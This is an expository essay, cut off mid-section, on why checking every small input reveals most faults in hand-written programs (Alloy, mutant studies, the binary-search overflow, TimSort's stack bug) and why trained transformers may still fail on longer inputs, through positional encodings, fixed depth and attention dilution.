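# Why checking small cases works for hand-written code and may fail for trained neural networks

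## The small-scope hypothesis and the question about trained networks

Programs usually have too many possible inputs to test them all. A routine that adds two 64-bit integers has about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs, and a machine checking a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to check them all. Software engineers therefore test some inputs and infer how the program handles the rest. One way to do this is to set a limit on input size, called the scope, and check every input within it, such as every list of at most five items. If the program handles all of these correctly, the engineer takes this as evidence that it handles longer lists correctly too. This inference relies on the small-scope hypothesis, the empirical claim that most faults in a design or program show up on some small input.

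It is much less clear whether the same inference works for a trained neural network, whose behaviour comes from examples instead of instructions that a person wrote. A network that adds every pair of three-digit numbers correctly may or may not add ten-digit numbers correctly, and the reasons for trusting small cases in code do not automatically apply to it.

### Jackson's hypothesis and the Alloy tool

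Software is hard to test because it is discontinuous. In *Dependable Software by Design* (2006), Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, contrasts it with mechanical engineering. A part that survives a large force will survive a slightly smaller one, because small physical changes mostly have small effects. But in a program, a correct answer on one input doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a similar one, so scattered tests leave gaps everywhere. Jackson proposed checking every small input, relying on an observation about where faults tend to lie.

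Jackson (1998), in *Boolean Compilation of Relational Specifications*, defined a scope as a cap on the number of objects of each type, such as at most three phones and two numbers in a model of a telephone switch. The cap has to be low because the number of possible values grows so fast. A relation among k objects, such as which phone is connected to which, either holds or fails for each of the k² ordered pairs, so it has 2^(k²) possible values. That is 512 for three objects and over 33 million for five. The small-scope hypothesis is that low caps are enough in practice. Jackson called it controversial and "purely empirical" because no mathematics describes how errors are distributed, which depends on the specifications people write.

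The early evidence came from experience. Jackson had learned nothing further from scopes above 6 when using Nitpick, the forerunner of Alloy. His *An Intermediate Design Language and its Analysis*, also from 1998, reported that a scope of 3 had been enough in almost all cases and that a few had needed 5 or 6. In hardware, engineers checked the Futurebus+ cache protocol, a set of rules for keeping processors' copies of shared memory consistent, with up to 8 processors and 3 buses, but 3 processors and 2 buses were enough to demonstrate every reported flaw. The obvious weakness of this evidence is that a tool that can search only small scopes can find only small counterexamples, so a fault that needs twenty objects would never have been counted. Futurebus+ is somewhat better evidence because the search went well past the size at which the flaws appeared, though only up to eight processors.

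Alloy, public since 1999, is a language for describing software designs and a tool for checking them. The user writes the design as logical constraints, adds a property that ought to hold, and picks a scope. The tool then looks for a counterexample, a situation that the design permits but that violates the property. Jackson's article *Alloy* (2019) describes the approach as running all small tests, though the tool does not run them one by one. Five relations among five objects already give about 10^37 states. Alloy instead translates the problem into a formula over single bits and passes it to a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. The solver usually examines only a tiny part of the space, but its result still covers every case within the scope.

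In one of Jackson's examples, a web browser design labels each request with an origin so that servers can refuse requests triggered by a hostile site. In 30 milliseconds, Alloy found a way around this defense that involves two servers and five messages. A page from the good server contains a request to the bad server. The bad server replies with a redirect that sends the browser back to the good server. Under the design's rules, the redirected request inherits the good server's label, so the good server accepts it. The sequence is short but odd, and a person choosing tests by hand could easily miss it. The full study behind this toy version covered five web-security mechanisms, and every bug turned up at a scope of 8 or below.

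A search that finds no counterexample is harder to interpret. Alloy's logic is undecidable (no algorithm can settle every question expressible in it), so a formula with no solution in one scope may still have one in a larger scope, as Jackson noted in *Automating First-Order Relational Logic* (2000). Cunha and Macedo, in *Automatic Unbounded Verification of Alloy Specifications with Prover9* (2012), warn of "a false sense of security" and recommend proofs without a size bound for critical uses. For some formulas, a bounded search can be conclusive. Momtahan, in *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy*, sketches a theorem that gives a threshold scope for such formulas. If no counterexample exists at that scope, none exists at any scope. For other formulas, the small-scope hypothesis remains a generalisation about what people write.

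The method also applies to running code, where it is called bounded exhaustive testing. Coppit, Yang and colleagues tried it on a reliability tool in use at NASA (*Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, 2005). Their version of the hypothesis is that any given fault will probably show up on some small input.

### Two claims that sound alike

A check on small inputs can turn out two ways, and each outcome draws on a different claim. Suppose the check finds a fault. What makes the fault important is usually an upward claim, that a fault on a small input recurs on large ones. Suppose instead that the check comes out clean. Reassurance then needs a downward claim, that any fault that exists also shows at a small size. For a program P and a scope k, with |y| for the size of an input y, the downward claim is:

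If some input x makes P break its specification, then some input y with |y| ≤ k does too.

In symbols, the hypothesis is ∃x fails(P, x) ⇒ ∃y (|y| ≤ k and fails(P, y)). The tester wants the contrapositive, which is that if P is right on every input of size at most k, then P is right on every input. Checking the small inputs establishes the "if" part but not the implication itself.

Neither claim follows from the other. A sorting routine that crashes on the empty list but is otherwise correct satisfies the downward claim with k = 0, yet its fault never recurs at a larger size. A routine that copies its input into a space with room for 1,000 items, and fails on anything longer, has a fault that recurs at every size from 1,001 up, but the downward claim is false of it for every k up to 1,000. So evidence that small bugs cause trouble at scale gives no reason to think that code with no faults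 in small cases is also correct in large ones.

Jackson's hypothesis is weaker than the implication because it is about most faults, not about one particular program. The value of passing a complete small check depends on what share of faulty programs fail on some small input. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are faulty, and 18 of those 20 fail on a small input. The check removes those 18, and 2 of the 82 programs that pass are faulty, or about 2%. If only 6 of the 20 fail on a small input, 94 programs pass and 14 of them are faulty, or about 15%, which is not much better than the 20% before testing. The check cannot measure the share of faulty programs it catches, and that share depends on how the programs were produced.

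For an individual program, reading the source can show that small cases catch every bug, not just a share of them. Sotoudeh (2025), in *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C*, starts from the intuition that a five-line routine for deleting an item from a linked list could hardly work at every size up to 1007 and then break at 1008, and asks what would justify that intuition. In one example, a program's first loop sets every entry of an array to zero, and its second loop raises an alarm at any entry that is not zero. Suppose the alarm goes off somewhere after the first entry of an array of length n. If we delete the first entry and run the program again, both loops do what they did before, with one round fewer, so the alarm also goes off on an array of length n − 1. Every failing array therefore has a shorter failing array, so any failure would imply one at length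 0 or 1, and those cases are easy to check directly.

That is a proof of the downward claim, and Sotoudeh's tool, Shrinker, automates it for C code that passes through a string, list or tree once or a few times. The argument works because the loop is a size-uniform procedure, meaning that it applies the same steps whatever the size of the input. The argument also requires the source code, because we can see from the text of the loop that the ninth round does the same thing as the eighth, but we could not learn this by running the program on a thousand arrays.

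### What a trained network is

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs the formula on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. People write the general shape of the formula and the training loop, but they don't write task-specific steps such as carrying a digit.

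Most of the relevant evidence concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence, such as the characters of "68+57=", and turns each item into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information across positions. For each position, it scores the positions available to that one, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. A small network then processes the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer produces probabilities for the next item. The system picks an item, appends it to the sequence, and runs the stack again.

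Attention computes a weighted average, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so attention alone can't distinguish 12 from 21. Designers usually add a positional encoding, a signal that marks each item's position in the sequence. Some encodings are tables with a separate learned entry for every position. If no training sequence reached position 50, training never adjusted the entry for that position. Other encodings follow a formula that extends to any position, but training may have covered only the lower part of its range.

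Length generalization means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. Addition is a popular test because adding digits lengthens the input without changing the rule, as Barman, Naim and Asher point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026). Success in arithmetic depends heavily on the positional encoding, data formatting and training conditions, so no single conclusion is likely to hold for all transformers.

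A transformer applies the same weights at every position, but this does not guarantee that it is size-uniform in the way a loop is. A loop runs for more rounds on a longer input, while a single pass through a transformer has the same number of layers for three digits as for three hundred. The transformer may also treat the same item differently at different positions, because the positional signal and the attention shares vary with where the item stands and what surrounds it.

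### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke supplied the plainest example of a rule that passes every small check. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defined an operation, quus, that fits all of that person's past sums:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Quus agrees with plus on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so a bounded exhaustive check with a scope of 56 finds no errors. But 68 quus 57 is 5, while 68 plus 57 is 125. Raising the scope to 1,000 would catch this error but would still miss a version of quus whose threshold is 1,001.

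Kripke asked what fact about a person's past use of "plus" makes the word mean addition. A network is an easier case in one respect, because its weights determine what it computes for 68 + 57, and anyone can enter the sum and check. The problem of untested inputs remains. Barman and colleagues treat the training data as the counterpart of past use and argue that success on a finite set of tests, even tests outside the training range, does not establish that a model has learned the rule. Taken strictly, the argument applies equally to hand-written code, since finitely many tests never rule out every quus-like rule, one that matches the intended rule on the tested inputs and differs elsewhere.

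With code, engineers have other grounds for dismissing quus. Somebody would have to write its extra branch, and programmers seldom write one without a reason. If the branch is there, a reader can see the number 57 and test on both sides of it. Every weight in a network can be printed out too, but no single weight need correspond to a step or a threshold, and a cutoff at 57 might exist only as the joint effect of thousands of weights. Reading the code that runs the transformer doesn't help, because the same code runs a network that computes plus and a network that computes quus. This is like reading an interpreter instead of the program it runs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its answers by studying its weights and internal activity, and they have to do this separately for each network.

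Training also weakens the check. It reduces error on inputs of the training lengths, which are often the lengths a tester can cover, so it favors networks that pass, including any that compute quus with a threshold beyond those lengths. This corresponds to the case in the invented tally above where few of the faulty programs fail on small inputs. It does not follow that trained networks usually compute quus. Training may reach a size-uniform procedure most easily, or it may more easily reach a patchwork of size-specific heuristics, rules that each give right answers only for some range of sizes or values. A perfect score on small sums is compatible with both, so it does not settle whether training produces plus or quus.

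## Hand-written code: why small cases reveal most faults, and the exceptions

Programmers usually write code that is size-uniform, so a mistake in it tends to cause trouble at small sizes too.

### A loop that stops one item early

This function, written in Python, should return the largest item of a list:

```
def largest(items):
    best = items[0]
    for i in range(1, len(items) - 1):
        best = max(best, items[i])
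    return best
```

Python counts positions from 0, so a list of n items has positions 0 to n − 1. The function takes the item at position 0 as the best so far, then goes through the later positions and keeps whichever item is larger. `range(1, m)` runs from 1 to m − 1, so m should be `len(items)`. The programmer wrote `len(items) - 1`, so the loop never reaches the last item.

On a list of one item, the function still returns the right answer. On [1, 2], the loop does not run, so the function wrongly returns 1. On [2, 1], the loop does not run either, but the function returns 2, which is correct. The function fails exactly when the last item is larger than all the others.

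Take a longer failing list, such as [4, 7, 1, 9], for which the function returns 7. If we delete any item except the 9, the 9 is still last and still the largest, so the shorter list fails too. We can keep deleting until only two items remain, as in [4, 9]. Every failing list therefore contains a failing list of two items, and a tester who checks all lists of length 2 is certain to find the fault. The function only compares items, so only their relative size matters, and the four lists of length 2 that can be made from 1 and 2 cover every case.

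The fault is also easier to hit on short lists. If the items are all different and in random order, the last item of an n-item list has a 1 in n chance of being the largest. The code therefore fails on half of two-item lists but only 0.1% of thousand-item lists, and a test with a hundred random thousand-item lists would miss the fault about 90% of the time.

With the "− 1" removed, the function is right at every length, which we can show by induction. Before the loop starts, `best` is the first item, so it is the largest item read so far. If `best` is the largest of the first k items, the next round replaces it with the larger of `best` and the next item, which is the largest of the first k + 1 items. So `best` is the largest item read so far after every round, including the last. This argument covers a list of a million items because the same line of code runs in round 3 and in round 999,999,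 and only the item it reads changes.

Running the function on short lists tests every part of the argument, though it doesn't prove them: the starting value, the step from one round to the next, and the stopping point. A mistake in one of these parts usually causes a wrong answer in the first few times the program uses that part. The other items in a long failing input often play no part in the failure, so we can delete them. Sotoudeh's tool proves that checking small cases works for some C programs. For most code nobody has such a proof, so testers rely on faults usually showing up in small cases.

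It is easy to write a program that breaks the pattern. This version has the correct loop, plus a rule that skips the last item if the list has more than 1,000 items:

```
def largest(items):
    stop = len(items)
    if len(items) > 1000:
        stop = stop - 1
    best = items[0]
    for i in range(1, stop):
        best = max(best, items[i])
    return best
```

Every list of up to 1,000 items now passes. Deleting an item from a failing list of 1,001 makes the failure disappear, so shrinking can't produce a smaller failing list. The induction also fails, because each round is still correct but the loop no longer always reaches the end of the list. Raising the scope far enough to expose the fault is infeasible, since 1,000 different items can be arranged in about 4 × 10^2567 orders. But the threshold is written in the code, as it is in a hand-written quus, and a tester who has seen it needs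 only one list of 1,001 items with the largest at the end. The tester can instead change the 1,000 to 3 and check every list of up to four items.

### Planting faults and counting how many small tests catch

Experiments can estimate how much real code behaves like the first function and how much like the second. One method is to plant faults in working programs and count how many of those faults small inputs expose.

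In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues measured how well testing every small input catches faults in ten Java data structures, including linked lists, search trees and a hash table. Their software made between 205 and 297 faulty versions of each, called mutants, for a total of 2,595, through small edits such as changing < to <= or swapping one variable or method call for another of a compatible type. A tool, Korat, then generated every valid input within a given scope, leaving out copies that differed only in the identity of their nodes. A mutant counted as caught if, on any of these inputs, it gave a different output from the original, broke the data structure's own rules, or ran out of time or memory.

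For the search tree, which stores items in order on a branching structure, the results were as follows:

| Scope (maximum nodes) | Inputs | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 26.1% |
| 2 | 20 | 69.9% |
| 3 | 90 | 79.8% |
| 4 | 408 | 92.6% |
| 5 | 1,880 | 98.5% |
| 6 | 8,772 | 99.3% |
| 7 | 41,300 | 99.3% |

At the largest scope Marinov and colleagues tabulated for each structure (5 or 7), the tests caught over 90% of the mutants for eight of the ten. The exceptions were the Fibonacci heap, at 88.9%, and the tree map, at 89.8%. These rates understate what the tests achieved, because some edits don't change a program's behaviour, and no test can catch those. The researchers inspected some of the surviving Fibonacci-heap mutants, and all of them behaved exactly like the original. They couldn't tell whether this was true of every tree-map survivor they inspected, but the survivors also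 passed at scope 8.

I would not read the figures as showing that a scope of 7 catches everything, though.

The catch rate was still rising at the last step for five of the ten structures. For the Fibonacci heap, it rose from 81.5% at scope 4 to 88.9% at scope 5, the largest scope tested.

One mutant of the search tree shows why the smallest scopes aren't enough. To remove an item, the program sometimes has to walk down a chain of right-hand children, using a loop that moves from the current node to its right child in each round. The mutant instead moves to the right child of the node where the walk began. In the first round these are the same node, so the mutant behaves correctly. In the second round it moves to the node it is already on, so it loops forever. A second round requires a tree of six nodes: the one being removed, its right child, and a chain of four on the left. Marinov and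 colleagues say five, but the code they print needs six, which is also the scope at which their catch rate levels off. The tests had run every line of the program by scope 5, but a tester who stopped there would have missed this fault.

Marinov and colleagues also checked whether the same number of larger inputs would catch more faults. For each structure, they drew a random sample from the largest scope, with as many inputs as the complete set one scope lower. The complete set caught more mutants for five structures, the same number for three, and fewer for two. However, where it caught more, the difference was at most one percentage point, and on the Fibonacci heap it fell short by more than five. This is decent evidence that small inputs are enough to catch most of these faults, but it does little to show that complete coverage beats random sampling.

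Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, repeated the exercise in answer-set programming, a very different kind of language. The programmer writes rules that define what counts as a solution, and a solver finds the solutions. A program for colouring a graph, for example, has a rule that linked nodes must have different colours. They made up to 300 mutants of each of 20 benchmark programs and measured scope by the number of distinct constants in the input, such as the names of nodes and colours.

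The catch rate often jumped at a particular scope. For graph colouring, it was 22% at scope 2, 43% at scope 3 and 95% at scope 4. For a program that finds paths through a labyrinth, the rate rose from 7% at scope 7 to 94% at scope 8. Oetsch and colleagues found that they could roughly predict the scope a program needed from its text. They added the number of constants named in the program to the largest number of variables in any one rule. The scope needed was always a few above this total. This is a rule of thumb, since no algorithm can decide in general whether a given scope is enough. But it fits the explanation above, because the size of a revealing test depended on the length of the rules, not on how large the inputs could become.

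The results weren't uniform. For a program that extracts information from text, the catch rate was 47% at scope 12 and 75% at scope 13, the largest tested, so it had not levelled off. Oetsch and colleagues also judged each mutant by comparing it with the correct original, which a tester of a new program doesn't have. A 2025 re-evaluation instead used test oracles, which are procedures that decide whether an output is right. Small scopes again revealed a high proportion of errors, but the proportion depended on the benchmark, and reliable scores required a suitable oracle.

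Planted faults are useful because we can count them, unlike the real faults that remain in a program. Marinov and colleagues justify using planted faults in place of real ones by citing earlier research suggesting that tests that catch most planted faults are likely to catch real ones.

The weakness is in how researchers make the mutants. Changing < to <= inside a loop introduces a fault, but the faulty line still runs at every input size. None of the edits to the Java programs adds a branch such as "if the list has more than 1,000 items", or replaces a wide number type with a narrow one. As Coppit and colleagues write, "An adversary can always seed faults beyond any given scope." A catch rate of 99% is therefore good evidence about slips in code that handles every size the same way, but almost none about how often programmers write code that treats large inputs differently.

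The choice of programs probably also favors the hypothesis. Sharma, Gligoric and colleagues (2011) note in *Testing Container Classes* that researchers have used lists, sets and maps to compare testing techniques. These structures consist mainly of nodes and links, with little arithmetic, so we would expect small cases to work well for them.

### Faults that nobody planted

Coppit and colleagues found real faults in Galileo, the reliability tool used at NASA. Its inputs are fault trees, diagrams of how failures of individual parts can combine to bring down a whole system. The team ran about 250,000 trees, covering every tree with up to five events and no extra constraints, which took about a week. They found eight faults in Galileo, three in its specification and three in the slower program they used to check its answers.

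One of the Galileo faults appeared in a tree with three parts, where the second and third were spares for the first, and a failure of the first also disabled the third. If the first part failed, the system should have carried on with the second, but Galileo counted the whole system as failed. Although the tree is tiny, users had probably never combined its two features in this way, and the resulting estimate wasn't obviously wrong. We can't tell from the study how many faults remained. Running all the trees with six events would have taken 355 years, and Coppit and colleagues were not as convinced of Galileo's correctness as they had hoped to be.

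*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in five distributed systems, which are programs that spread data or work across many machines. The systems were Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Three machines or fewer were enough to reproduce almost all of the failures.

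This is some of the best evidence for the downward claim, that any fault also shows at a small size. Unlike the early evidence for Alloy, these failures came from systems in everyday use, and no testing tool had limited their size. But the number of machines is only one measure of size, and a failure on three machines may still require a large amount of data or an unusual sequence of events. Also, a fault that appears only on thousands of machines would affect few users, so it would seldom turn up in a random sample of reports.

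### Binary search and the billion-item array

Binary search finds an item in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. The program keeps two positions, `low` and `high`, that mark the ends of this part. It looks up the item halfway between them, and if that item is too small, it continues with the upper half. If the item is too large, it continues with the lower half. The usual way to find the middle is:

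```
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

This line is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but not for Java's `int` type. An `int` has 32 bits, so its largest value is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps around to a negative number.

Suppose an array has 1.5 billion items and the one we want is near the end. At first, `low` is 0 and `high` is 1,499,999,999, so the middle is position 749,999,999. The item there is too small, so `low` becomes 750,000,000. The next sum should be 2,249,999,999, but this exceeds the limit and wraps around to −2,044,967,297. Half of that is about −1.02 billion, which is not a valid array position. Java stops with an error, while the same mistake in C has unpredictable results. A search for an item in the lower half of the same array works correctly.

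*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that this fault had gone unnoticed for about nine years in Bloch's own code in Java's standard library. It appears only with an array of about a billion (2^30) items. Jon Bentley had published a version with the same fault in the book *Programming Pearls*, after proving it correct and testing it. Bentley described the line as setting the middle to the average of the two ends, which is true only while the sum of the ends fits in the number type. The Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) pointed out that the problem arises in languages that use machine arithmetic, such as C and Java. In a language whose whole numbers can grow as needed, the same line would be correct.

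The program's plus sign computes something like quus, with a threshold in the billions. One of Bloch's repairs is `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never produces a number larger than `high`.

Small tests can also expose the fault if we use narrower numbers. With 4-bit numbers, which run from −8 to 7, a search for the last item of a five-item array eventually adds 4 and 4. The sum wraps around to −8, and the search fails. Small tests missed the fault only because 32-bit numbers can hold much larger sums without overflowing.

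### TimSort and the stack that was too short

TimSort is the default sorting algorithm in Java, Android and Python, and de Gouw and de Boer put the number of computers, phones and cloud services using it "well into the billions". In 2015, they and their colleagues tried to prove that Java's version was correct and found that it could crash. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) describes the fault in full.

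TimSort goes through an array from left to right and divides it into runs, stretches that are already in order. If a run is too short, the algorithm extends it to a minimum length by sorting a few more items into it. It records the length of each run on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end, and from time to time merges neighbouring runs into longer ones.

The merging is supposed to maintain the rule that each length on the stack is greater than the next one, and greater than the sum of the next two. Under this rule, the lengths grow quickly going back through the stack, so a few dozen entries are enough for any array that Java allows. The programmers relied on this to save memory, reserving 5 places on the stack for arrays of fewer than 120 items, 10 for fewer than 1,542, 19 for fewer than 119,151, and 40 for anything longer.

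However, the merging code checks the rule only for the last three entries. Suppose the stack holds 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of length 30 arrives:

1. The last three lengths are now 25, 20 and 30. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the rule is broken. Because 25 is also less than 30, the program merges the runs of length 25 and 20.
2. The stack is now 120, 80, 45, 30. The last three entries obey the rule, since 80 is greater than 45 + 30 and 45 is greater than 30, so the merging stops.
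3. But 120 is less than 80 + 45. The rule is broken at an entry that the program did not check.

Nothing goes wrong immediately. The five runs contain 275 items in total, an array of that size has 10 places on its stack, and the program still sorts it correctly. The trouble is that the stack can now hold shorter runs than the programmers assumed, and therefore more of them. De Gouw and colleagues worked out how to build arrays that break the rule as often as possible, and compared the number of places these need with the number reserved:

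| Items in the array | Places needed in the worst case | Places reserved |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 5 | 10 |
| 65,536 | 21 | 19, later 24 |
| 131,072 | 23 | 40 |
| 67,108,864 | 41 | 40 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 49 | 40 |

So the original version could crash on an array of 65,536 items, was safe at 131,072, and could crash again at about 67 million. After a bug report, the maintainers raised the stack size from 19 to 24, which stopped the crash in the middle range but did not fix its cause. De Gouw and colleagues found the cause because their proof required the rule to hold for the whole stack. Their corrected version checks the last four entries, and they produced a computer-checked proof that it never crashes.

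How large a case is needed to reveal this fault depends on what the tester checks. Small checks of the sorted output would miss it, because the crash requires tens of millions of items in a very particular arrangement, and no exhaustive check could come near that size. But the broken rule, which was written in a comment next to the code, can be checked on a stack of only five runs. Run lengths of 14, 10, 3, 2 and 4 break it in the same way as the example above, so a tester could find the fault by running the merging code alone on all 537,824 stacks of five runs with lengths up to 14 and checking the rule each time.

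### Where size enters the code

The step that each of these programs repeats is sound in principle. Binary search halves the range each time, and merging two sorted runs gives a longer sorted run. The programs fail because their behaviour also depends on size in another way, through a number type that holds values only up to a limit or through thresholds that decide how much memory to reserve. A table with a fixed number of entries can cause the same problem. The learned position tables in some transformers, described earlier, are an example outside ordinary code.

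For hand-written programs, the small-scope hypothesis is most reliable when the same instructions handle every size and no built-in limit comes into play. Engineers can often handle the other cases by finding the limits and lowering them. If a program stores incoming data in a buffer that holds 10,000 items and mishandles a full buffer, no test with fewer than 10,000 items will show the fault. If engineers reduce the capacity to 3, a short test will. This doesn't always work, because some programs cannot run below a certain capacity and some limits are hard to change.

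The engineer also has to notice the limit. The 1,000 in the altered `largest` function and the thresholds in TimSort are obvious, although it took an attempted proof to show that TimSort's 40 places were too few. The limit in binary search was harder to see because it comes from the word `int`, and no number appears in the faulty line. Programmers read `int` so often that they missed the fault for two decades in a published and supposedly proven program.

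## Theory: what changes in a transformer as inputs grow, and how long a test must be

A transformer can have a built-in size limit, as the faulty versions of binary search and TimSort do, even if it has learned a correct procedure.

### One set of weights for every position

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer without positional encodings defines a function on sequences of every length, because it uses the same weights at every position. If the weights carry out a correct procedure on short sequences, the same procedure may work on long ones.

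Their simplest example is counting. The prompt contains two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the network has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. It can find the two numbers, write the first, and keep adding one until it reaches the second. None of these steps depends on how long the count is. Transformers trained on counts of up to 60 items were almost perfect at 150, the longest length tested. The training counts could start and end anywhere between 0 and 155, so the network had probably seen every number followed by the next one. This made the task easier, because only the length was new.

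Positional encodings weaken this sharing. Some tasks require them, but they also let a transformer learn a rule that holds only at certain positions.

### A fixed number of layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which becomes a problem when longer inputs need more steps. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the task is to work out their final order from a list of rearrangements such as "swap the first two cups". A loop would apply the rearrangements one at a time. A transformer can use fewer layers by merging neighbouring rearrangements in rounds, combining the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Each round halves the number left, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 rearrangements to one, and twenty rounds reduce about a million to one.

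If each round takes one layer, a ten-layer network that uses this method is right on every list of up to 1,024 rearrangements, but it runs out of layers on longer lists. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows more generally that a transformer with d layers can handle tasks of this kind up to a length that grows exponentially with d. A transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can handle them at every length.

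Most computer scientists doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the limit. *Let Me Think!* (2025) reviews proofs that threshold circuits of constant depth can closely approximate fixed-depth transformers. Each gate in such a circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and a signal passes through at most a fixed number of gates however long the input is. Researchers commonly conjecture that these circuits cannot determine whether a path connects two points in a graph. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, report a similar belief about tracking rearrangements.

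In principle, a transformer can get around the limit by writing out intermediate results, because it makes another pass through its layers for each item it writes. Networks that repeat the same layers as many times as needed can also get around it.

### Attention spreads out

Attention turns scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose a network needs one particular item, whose score is m higher than the scores of the n − 1 other items. If each of the others has score s, the weight on the needed item is:

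e^(s+m) / (e^(s+m) + (n − 1)e^s) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−m))

This weight falls as n grows, even though the scores stay the same:

| Items (n) | Weight if m = 5 | Weight if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 149 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.18 |

The weight on the right item drops to one half when the number of rivals reaches e^m, which is about 148 for a lead of m = 5. To keep the weight at one half among a million items, the lead would have to be about 13.8. So a network can give the right item the highest score every time and still put most of its weight on the others once there are enough of them.

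In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues prove that if attention scores stay within a fixed range, every attention weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of items. This condition holds if the inputs come from a finite vocabulary and every layer computes a continuous function. For such a network, there is a length beyond which no single item gets even 1% of the weight.

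That length can vary greatly within one network. Veličković and colleagues ran two of Google's Gemma language models on a file of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each attention head, a unit that computes its own set of weights. The average gap in the smaller model was 5.7. By the formula above, a head with that gap can put at most 7% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens. The head with the largest gap in the same model, 14.8, could put more than 99% of its weight on one of 4,000 tokens, but only about 21% on one of ten million.

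They also trained a small network with a single attention head, on sets of at most 16 items, to report a property of the largest item. This task is close to that of the `largest` function, which works at every length once its loop is correct. The network's accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 81.3% at 256, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Dilution probably isn't the only cause. In a bigger set, other items tend to be closer to the largest one, and the network sometimes gave the highest score to the wrong item. An adjustment that sharpened the attention after training raised accuracy only to 57.7% at 1,024 items and 14.0% at 16,384.

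Dilution does less harm to tasks that depend on all the items. To check whether most symbols in a string are 1s, a network can give every position the same weight and test whether the average is above one half. But one extra 1 among n symbols changes the average by only 1/n, and when n is large enough, rounding hides that difference.

Designers can counter dilution by multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the input length. The weight on the needed item then becomes 1 / (1 + (n − 1)n^(−m)), which approaches 1 as n grows if m is greater than 1. The size limit from dilution therefore comes from the usual design, and much of the theory below assumes a design without that limit.

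### Programs written in a transformer's operations

A transformer can run some procedures on inputs of every length, but not others. Researchers study which ones using RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Zhou and colleagues used a version called RASP-L, in which each line corresponds to at most one layer. RASP-L has no loops because a transformer can't repeat a layer as often as the input requires.

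Their RASP-Generalization Conjecture gives three conditions under which a transformer that has mastered its training lengths is likely to handle longer inputs:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A simple RASP-L program can do it too.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then goes wrong elsewhere.

The third condition is meant to exclude rules like quus. In Python, quus takes more code than plus because it needs an extra branch, so a learner that preferred short programs would choose plus. But in RASP-L, ordinary addition is hard to write, and a program that works only at the training lengths may be shorter than a fully correct one, so the same learner could choose the wrong rule.

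Zhou and colleagues' experiments matched the conjecture. Transformers generalised well to inputs 10 items longer than those in training only on tasks with short RASP-L programs. When the researchers changed the format of addition problems so that a short program existed, transformers trained from scratch generalised on addition too. They do not claim that the trained weights contain the RASP-L program, and they expect accuracy to decline eventually as inputs grow, even on tasks with short programs.

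RASP-L lacks a full formal definition, so later researchers mostly use C-RASP, a version based on counting. At each position, a C-RASP program can count the earlier positions (including the current one) that meet some condition. It can also add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". This program, adapted from Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, checks whether a string of brackets is balanced and never more than four deep:

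```
opened = number of "(" so far
closed = number of ")" so far
good   = (opened - closed >= 0) and (opened - closed <= 4)
bad    = number of positions so far where good is false
accept = (bad == 0) and (opened == closed)
```

The program computes every line at every position, and its answer is the value of `accept` at the last position. For the string `())(`, the difference between `opened` and `closed` is 1, 0, −1, 0. The totals match at the end, but the program rejects the string because the difference is negative at the third position. The same five lines work for a string of any length, so the procedure is size-uniform without a loop. The program has depth two because `bad` counts positions using the results of earlier counts, which corresponds to two transformer layers.

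### A guarantee without a length

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealised kind of training. For each length n, this training picks a transformer that is right on every input up to length n/2, while keeping a measure of complexity close to its minimum. If a C-RASP program can do the task, from some n onwards every transformer picked this way is right up to length n. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many possible procedures. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so once training covers those lengths, only right ones are left.

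The theorem does not specify how large n has to be. It also allows programs to use position only through repeating patterns, such as odd and even positions, and fixed distances, such as "the item just before this one".

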